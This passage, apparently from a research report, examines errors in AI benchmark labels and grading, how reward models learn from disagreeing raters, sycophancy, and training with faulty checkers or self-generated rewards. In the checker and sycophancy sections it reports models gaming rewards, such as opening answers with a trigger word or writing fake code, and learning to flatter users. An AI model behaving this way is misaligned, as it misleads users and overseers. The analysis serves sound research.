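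Coding benchmarks provide more direct evidence. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in a real software project and must write a fix that passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

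OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. Their scores therefore partly measured how much of the benchmark they had memorized.

### Benchmarks that auditors corrected or abandoned

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix a faulty benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. It later re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

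That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description never mentioned. In another 26, they checked for features the description left out. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in this way, so the total could be higher. Tests that accept faulty solutions would be especially easy to miss, because models pass them.

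In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

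The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so 70% is not a ceiling. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be undeserved, because for 9.4% of the tasks, the problem that the engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. The faults therefore raise some scores and lower others.

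FrontierMath, a collection of original and very difficult mathematics problems, had even more errors but is still in use. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

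Scores rose after the correction but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. We would expect this if most of the errors were unrelated to any particular model's mistakes. Because scores rose, anyone comparing an old score with a new one could mistake the correction for progress, so Epoch AI has retested some earlier models on the new version.

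Small benchmarks can also be sensitive to a single correction. The hardest section of FrontierMath originally had 50 problems, so each was worth two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction to the wording of one problem. Epoch AI tested the corrected problem only on models that had scored above 10% on that section, and two of them solved it, both versions of GPT-5.2.

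### A correct label and a faulty marking rule

Even when the label is correct, a model can lose marks if the grading program uses the wrong rule to compare answers with the label. The risk is higher when answers are long or the model has to carry out a task.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of tool use, in which a model completes tasks by calling other programs. Three experts reviewed 496 attempts from four families of benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The rate ranged from 9.8% to 30.5%.

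In one task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The model correctly answered $708 ($402 plus $306), but the marking program failed it because the answer didn't contain the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a model that should have returned two orders transferred the customer to a human instead. It passed because the program mainly checked the database, which had not changed.

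Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran one benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same model. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the model had a 69% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The scores therefore varied about as much as they would if the model could not reliably pass or fail any task. Some of the variation came from the model, which attempted every task again in each run, and some from the marking, because a language model wrote new criteria each time.

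The researchers promote their own benchmark, whose verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time. It used different tasks, so this match rate doesn't show that its marking method is better.

The marking rule matters just as much in tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to state false or unsupported things. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra", and a model replies "Canberra, which became the capital instead of Sydney or Melbourne." The addition is true but missing from the reference. The reply counts as a hallucination if the reference must support every claim, but not if only false claims count.

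Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared the two rules on 900 answers that a person had checked for factual errors. The person found hallucinations in 51% of the answers from one model, Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of those same answers as hallucinations when told to look for support in the reference, and 59% when told to look for factual errors. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 54% and 52% as hallucinations under the same two instructions, so a more capable judge does not necessarily apply the first instruction strictly.

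If a developer tested hallucination detectors against GPT-5.4's stricter labels, a program that flagged everything would score 99%. The strict rule suits summaries, where every claim should come from the source, but it becomes a problem when a benchmark presents the result as a measure of factual accuracy.

### Labels that expire

Some labels become wrong as knowledge changes, as happened to those that listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, found signs of this when they tested a program that detects contradictions between documents. They examined 50 cases in which the program disagreed with the human labels, and in 28 the label was wrong or out of date. They don't report how many of the 28 were out of date rather than wrong from the start.

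Expired labels are especially damaging to rankings because they favour older models. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's answers change each year, so that about 6% are out of date after three years. A new model that knows the current answer to 97% of the questions will score about 91%. An older model whose training data ended when the key was written, and which knew 95% of the answers then, will still score 95%.

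Putting a date in the question can keep some benchmark answers from going out of date. For example, "Who is prime minister?" can become "Who was prime minister in June 2024?", which has a lasting answer. But a question about a fixed date doesn't test whether the model knows about recent changes, so a test of current knowledge still needs regular updates.

### Correcting a key with the models it tests

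Models can help find wrong labels, but letting them influence the corrections can build their mistakes into the answer key. Suppose all the labels in a 1,000-question benchmark are correct and a model answers 100 questions wrongly. Reviewers read its explanations for those 100 answers and are persuaded by 20. They change those 20 labels to match the model's answers, and its score rises from 90% to 92%, although the benchmark has become less accurate.

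*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure with this risk. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in summaries of news articles, and two reviewers, both co-authors, then examined cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. The reviewers could see the models' answers and reasons. If they could not settle a case, they took a majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models.

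When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases from one dataset and 87% from the other. Relabeling raised Gemini's accuracy on the first dataset from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong. But the reviewers were not specialists, and the study did not test how often they would have reached the same verdict without the models' arguments.

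They also did not review cases where the models agreed with the original label, so they would have missed any mistake that the models and the original annotators shared. Liu and colleagues' check of 50 errors has the same limitation, since it covered only disagreements.

Reviewers can reduce the risk by judging each question before they see any model's answer, as OpenAI's engineers did for SWE-Bench Pro. They can also check a random sample of undisputed questions to estimate how many shared errors remain. Finally, they can rely on models that are not being evaluated on the benchmark, although models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

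### Scoring questions on which people disagree

Checking will not produce a single correct label for every question. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, therefore keeps uncertain items separate from the verified and corrected ones. For questions of judgement, a benchmark can compare the model's answers with the distribution of human answers instead of a single label.

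A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the share of people who gave that answer. Suppose three of five raters say that a video is intolerant. The target is then 0.6, and a lower score is better:

| How often the model says "intolerant" | Judged by the majority label | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right | (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 |
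| 60% | Right | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 |
| 40% | Wrong | (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 |

The model that always outputs "intolerant" scores better than the 40% model on the majority label but worse on the Brier score, because its answers don't reflect the disagreement.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) reported results separately for agreed and disputed questions. Raters had assessed 300 TikTok posts about a state election in Saxony, Germany, on five questions. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, so the researchers scored those questions against the majority label. Raters agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking, so the researchers used the Brier score and a similar measure for those questions.

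The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family did about as well as the medium-sized one on the agreed questions but worse on some of the disputed ones. Its Brier score for intolerance was 0.31, against 0.17 for the medium-sized model. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often reflect human disagreement better. Their evidence comes mainly from Gemma, since in Qwen 2.5 VL, the other family they tested, the largest model did best in four of six comparisons.

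The scores are also poor in absolute terms. A program that gave every post a 50% chance of being intolerant could never score worse than 0.25, because no target is more than 0.5 away. The largest and smallest Gemma models both scored worse than 0.25 on intolerance and on entertainment. This would not have been visible if the benchmark had reported only the agreed questions.

A good Brier score shows only that a model can predict a particular group of raters, not that the group is right.

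### Does an answer hide a conflict in the evidence?

For factual disputes, another option is to test whether an answer reveals that its sources disagree. Most measures of factual support instead count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it.

ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues developed, checks each document separately. A language model splits an answer into individual claims, then marks each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The results produce two scores:

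- the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts
- the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents divided by supporting and contradicting documents together

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a chatbot has two Russian and two Ukrainian articles, and answers that Russia controls Crimea and that Crimea is part of Russia. All four articles support the claim about control, but they split two against two on the claim about ownership. One of the two claims is in conflict, so the first score is 0.5. The second score is the average of 0 for the control claim and 0.5 for the ownership claim, or 0.25. If the chatbot had instead written that governments disagree about who owns Crimea, both scores could have been zero.

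Liu and colleagues tested the underlying program on 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. It correctly identified 90% of the conflicts and 98% of the cases without one. They then had three models write short reports on 100 contentious subjects, using contradictory web pages. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one page. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement made little difference. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4%.

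Part of that result may come from the measure. A careful writer might say "Russia regards Crimea as its territory. Ukraine regards it as occupied." The program can split this into two claims and count each as taking a side, although together they describe the dispute fairly. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why their most detailed instructions, which asked models to attribute claims to sources, sometimes made the scores worse.

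ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable. If nine scientific reviews support a claim and one conspiracy website contradicts it, the first score counts the claim as fully in conflict, while the second gives it a value of 0.1. ConflictScore can reward a model for hedging on a settled question, as the tests of even-handedness for political bias can.

The measure was still useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They showed models the conflicts in their sources and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 1 to 2.5 points for three other models. General instructions to weigh the evidence produced smaller gains.

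The feedback also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. One model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and first chose the benchmark's answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal. It switched after seeing several apparently authoritative pages that said chewing it was illegal too.

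## What does a reward model learn when raters disagree about what is true?

A reward model learns roughly how often raters chose each kind of answer, but not why they disagreed or which of them was right. Training a model on that reward can turn a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model's answers. Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, so a model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong. Developers can replace raters with AI judges, automatic checkers or a vote among the model's own answers. Training often still works when these substitutes make random mistakes, but it can fail badly when the model learns to trigger a mistake or already makes the same one.

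### From choices to scores

Raters usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The standard way to turn their choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If *r*(a) and *r*(b) are the scores of two replies, the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(a) − *r*(b)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

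If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the formula fits this split when A scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 more than B. The gap would be the same whether every rater found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards A, or 60% were certain of A and 40% were certain of B. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that some raters have no preference and choose only because the task requires it.

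### How a majority becomes near certainty

Developers next train the language model to write replies that score well. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, because a model that pursues the score alone can drift into strange text. The penalty is a strength, *β*, multiplied by the average of log(new probability/original probability). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known solution to this problem. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

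original probability × exp(*r*/*β*).

With a penalty of strength 0.1, a reward gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of A by exp(4.05), or about 58, so if the two answers began equally likely, the odds end at about 58 to 1 in A's favor.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Probability of A, *β* = 1 | Probability of A, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98.3% |
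| 70% | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% |

With no penalty, even a 51% majority would lead the model to give A every time. These results assume ideal training that runs to completion. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the effect.

The original model's probabilities also affect the result. If it gave A a 10% probability, training on the same 60–40 split with *β* = 1 would raise that to only 14%. Xiao and colleagues found that before this training, their models often gave one of two sampled replies nearly all the probability. A minority view, or even a majority one, can then end up with almost no probability, an outcome they call preference collapse.

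Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the model's probabilities match those implied by the reward model. In tests, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, although the Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Matching makes sense when someone asks for a drink recommendation, but not when the evidence has settled the question.

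### What the average leaves out

Raters can disagree for reasons the training data does not record. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these reasons hidden context. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

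Suppose including the information reduces the benefit to 80% of users by one unit and increases it for the other 20% by ten units. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response with the information 1.39 points lower than the one without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, because a choice does not show how much the rater cares.

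They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule, and their version scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters can in an election held under that rule.

On a factual question, Borda count can reward false balance. Suppose 45% of raters believe a claim is true, 45% believe it is false, and 10% think the evidence is divided. Both large groups would rather read "the evidence is divided" than the opposite of their own view. Raters therefore prefer that answer to each of the others 55% of the time, and it gets the highest score even if the evidence for one side is overwhelming.

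Much of the disagreement in real preference data has causes other than disputes about what is true. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style. They also found that neither Bradley-Terry reward models nor LLM judges accounted for these disagreements properly.

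### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that every rater finds mediocre and one that half of them love and half hate might have the same average score, but the second would have a much wider distribution.

The researchers tested their method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data did not show which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then calculated *r*², the share of variation in scores that the visible text explained. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the method could detect the conflict without labels.

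The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model preferred it for 32.1% when the researchers used its average scores, but for only 13.4% when they judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores. With this second method, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

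Raters' choices alone may not determine such distributions. If the gap between two answers' average scores and the width of both distributions doubled, raters' expected choices would stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to address this. Existing preference data lacks these labels, so they come from other reward models or an LLM judge, whose errors could then enter the new model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) checked predicted distributions against repeated human ratings. Its model predicted separate clusters of scores more often when raters were polarised.

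Other methods weight groups of raters separately. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists several, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to satisfy the least satisfied group as much as possible. It warns that such methods can still select one answer where several are acceptable. They are also better suited to tastes than to facts, since the group least satisfied with a correct answer may be mistaken.

### Why did reward models trained on facts lean left?

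One way to avoid disagreement among raters is to train a reward model on facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on each of four factual datasets, including science questions and statements based on Wikipedia. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also favored the left-leaning statements.

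Political material in the training data is an unlikely cause. An audit found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training.

Another possibility is that true statements happened to share wording with left-leaning ones. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to penalise the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that considered only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but no clear relationship on the other three. It could have missed subtler patterns, though. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the left-leaning ones may also have been better written in some way that the researchers' checks missed.

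Right-leaning statements might also be false more often, so a model that learned to reject falsehoods would reject more of them. Removing explicitly political items makes a direct effect less likely, but the experiment did not rule out an indirect one. The results by topic do not fit this explanation very well. We would expect the lean to be strongest where the evidence is clearest, but in the fact-trained models it was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change. On taxation and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

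The models may instead have absorbed the lean in pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (*r* = 0.88).

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that reward models can inherit values in this way. They trained reward models based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on the same preference data, then compared how the models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". Removing most of the difference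 took about 100,000 comparisons, far more than the 4,000 statements in Fulay and colleagues' dataset of generated facts.

This makes inheritance the most plausible explanation, but Christian and colleagues did not test left–right politics. There is also evidence against inheritance. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, in which base models were more right-leaning and moved left after fine-tuning. Measuring a model's political lean before and after training it on facts would help settle the question.

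No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with current models, and results from related work are mixed. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found a similar effect of size in chat models, using a German voting advice questionnaire. But Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys and found that they most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. These results don't directly conflict, because Elle measured how well the models matched each group's answers across hundreds of questions, not whether they preferred left-leaning statements.

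A model's apparent political lean can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift, which may be partly because a model that already leans left has less room to move further left.

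### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate. It is especially difficult for reward models because raters can agree closely with one another and still reward the wrong answer.

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

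In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability", as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) puts it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an account in which OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training.

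Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes the problem worse. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 55% to 45%. With a penalty of strength 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. If it had initially agreed only 1% of the time, it would end up agreeing 7% of the time. The same training therefore does much less harm to a model that is already confident of the fact.

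To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

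They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others. The score gap predicted the direction of the change, which is good evidence that the reward caused it.

A rater may choose the agreeable answer out of politeness or because they share the false belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared false beliefs are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they have not tested this. If they are right, feedback from a chatbot's own users would be riskier than feedback from separate raters.

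They also propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief, and prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But to apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and have a program that detects agreement with them. A model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in models with no post-training, and a later attempt that did not reproduce this on OpenAI's models. The paper also describes a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast,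 cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic.

### Nine AI judges, about two votes

LLM judges are much cheaper than people, and a developer can combine several in the hope that their mistakes cancel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

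If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so together they counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8.

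The panel's majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% expected from equally accurate judges with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people had disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But if a developer used the panel's verdicts as a reward, agreement among panel members on such a reading would still look like independent confirmation.

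### How much checker error can training tolerate?

For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such checkers make mistakes. Simple answer-matching programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for example because a model wrote 0.5 instead of 1/2. LLM judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers.

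Training typically compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction *m* of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for an incorrect one by

*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*.

As with randomly swapped labels, the model should still learn in the right direction while *J* is above zero, but more slowly. If *J* is below zero, the reward favours wrong answers.

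*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model that was learning to write code. The direction of learning matched the sign of *J*, but the errors also lowered the final scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 20.8% with a perfect checker. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

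Errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Learning was also mostly just delayed when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid that format. In other runs, the model could trigger an error because the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

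When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, but its arithmetic was mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, which left the model little to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64.3% instead of reaching 85.6%. When the word was "python", the model wrote fake code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a word that is rare at first can end up in every answer once the model earns rewards for it.

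LLM judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the judge tended to accept generic openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A judge may also become less reliable as the model it evaluates improves. In a test without reference answers, the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

Results on random errors conflict more than the theory suggests. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to differences in models, training budgets and penalties for departing from the original model.

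Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answer keys by replacing correct answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. A mathematical correction for random errors did not help, even when they supplied the true error rate.

Some of the apparent tolerance for wrong rewards may not be real. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model could also reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from their openings, which suggests that it had seen them in training. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

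### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer without an answer key can have a model answer the same question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. This method, called test-time reinforcement learning, worked well in its first tests. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model gives 32 answers to a question and all are wrong. Eight give the same number, so they are rewarded as the majority answer, and the other 24 are scattered. Those 24 correctly receive no reward, so 75% of the rewards are right. But training encourages the model to repeat only the eight answers that share an error.

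*TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training. This is a reason to count these errors separately, because overall reward accuracy can look good while the model grows more confident in its mistakes.

*Co-RL* (2026) proves that when a model's answers are split between a correct one and a single wrong one, training of this kind pushes the probability of the correct answer towards 100% if it starts above 50%, and towards zero if it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that with more than two answers, training favours whichever answer is most probable at the start, whether or not it is true. A model that learned to place Crimea in Ukraine 70% of the time, because 70% of its documents did, would therefore end up giving that answer every time, without seeing any new evidence.

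*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports more optimistic results. In five models, the changes produced by training on majority votes matched those produced by training on correct answers about as closely as the changes from two sets of correct answers matched each other. A model's parameters affect its answers to all questions, and less than 1% of the change in its answer to a question came from training on that question. Unrelated errors on different questions therefore push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel. Models trained on correct answers still performed better in the end.

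The two results are compatible if errors on different questions are largely unrelated. That may be true of arithmetic mistakes, but it is less likely for a political slant or a planted story, which can push answers to many questions in the same direction.

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, every reward that came only from the model itself eventually led to collapse on large training sets, usually within about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. The damage may not show in average scores. Across three models, training lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although the chance of a correct first answer stayed flat or rose.

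A bonus for unusual answers can prevent this loss of variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus worked if the training program added it before rescaling the rewards, but not after. The bonus does not indicate which unusual answers are correct.

A small amount of outside checking can prevent collapse. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a program accepted the majority answer only if it had a formal proof. Three models trained this way had about the same average scores across nine benchmarks as when they were trained on the correct answers. In one case, the averages were 35.4% and 35.6%.

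## Can models be tied to reliable reference data?

Developers can tie a model to reference data, meaning sources they treat as more reliable than the general web, in four ways. They can select what the model trains on, mark where each text came from, retrieve documents when a user asks a question, or reward answers that documents support. Retrieval from a curated collection has produced by far the largest improvements. Marking sources has produced small ones, and nobody has shown that filtering a corpus changes which claims a model treats as true. A 2026 attempt to reproduce five reward methods found almost no benefit. All four approaches also pass on errors in the reference data, and some widely trusted references are now disputed.

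### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to avoid machine-written text is to use only pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This works even for pages without a publication date, because the text must have existed when the crawler saved it.

This approach becomes more outdated every year. A model trained only on such an archive would not know about any election since 2022. It would also learn falsehoods published before then, including those in state media coverage of Crimea from 2014.

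### Removing propaganda by domain and topic

The clearest published case of a developer removing state propaganda from pretraining data is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the developers first blocked web domains in every language, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts and other known sources of disinformation. They still found a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used a statistical method to group the documents into 200 clusters by shared words, and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

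The developers say they are legally required to block the sanctioned sites, but the sanctions ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it isn't obvious that training a model counts as either. They have a stronger reason for the second step. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a later law restricts favourable speech about LGBT people. Russian text on these subjects therefore over-represents the state's view, and a model that matches the frequencies in its training text would learn that imbalance.

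But a topic filter removes text on a subject whether or not it is accurate, so it could discard an exiled newspaper's report on the war along with a state television script. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance from sources such as forums, where Russians discuss public affairs.

The model's developers also can't say whether the filtering worked. They didn't train a second model without it for comparison because that would have cost too much, and they didn't test for political bias because suitable benchmarks don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

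Blocking domains also misses copies on other sites. Waight and colleagues found that 88% of the documents matching Chinese state text were on such sites. Published credibility ratings have the same weakness because they apply to whole domains. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which presents an open dataset of such ratings, recommends treating them as "one signal among many".

### Screening a corpus for machine-written text

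Most AI detectors score one page at a time. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed scoring a whole batch of documents before training, using three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
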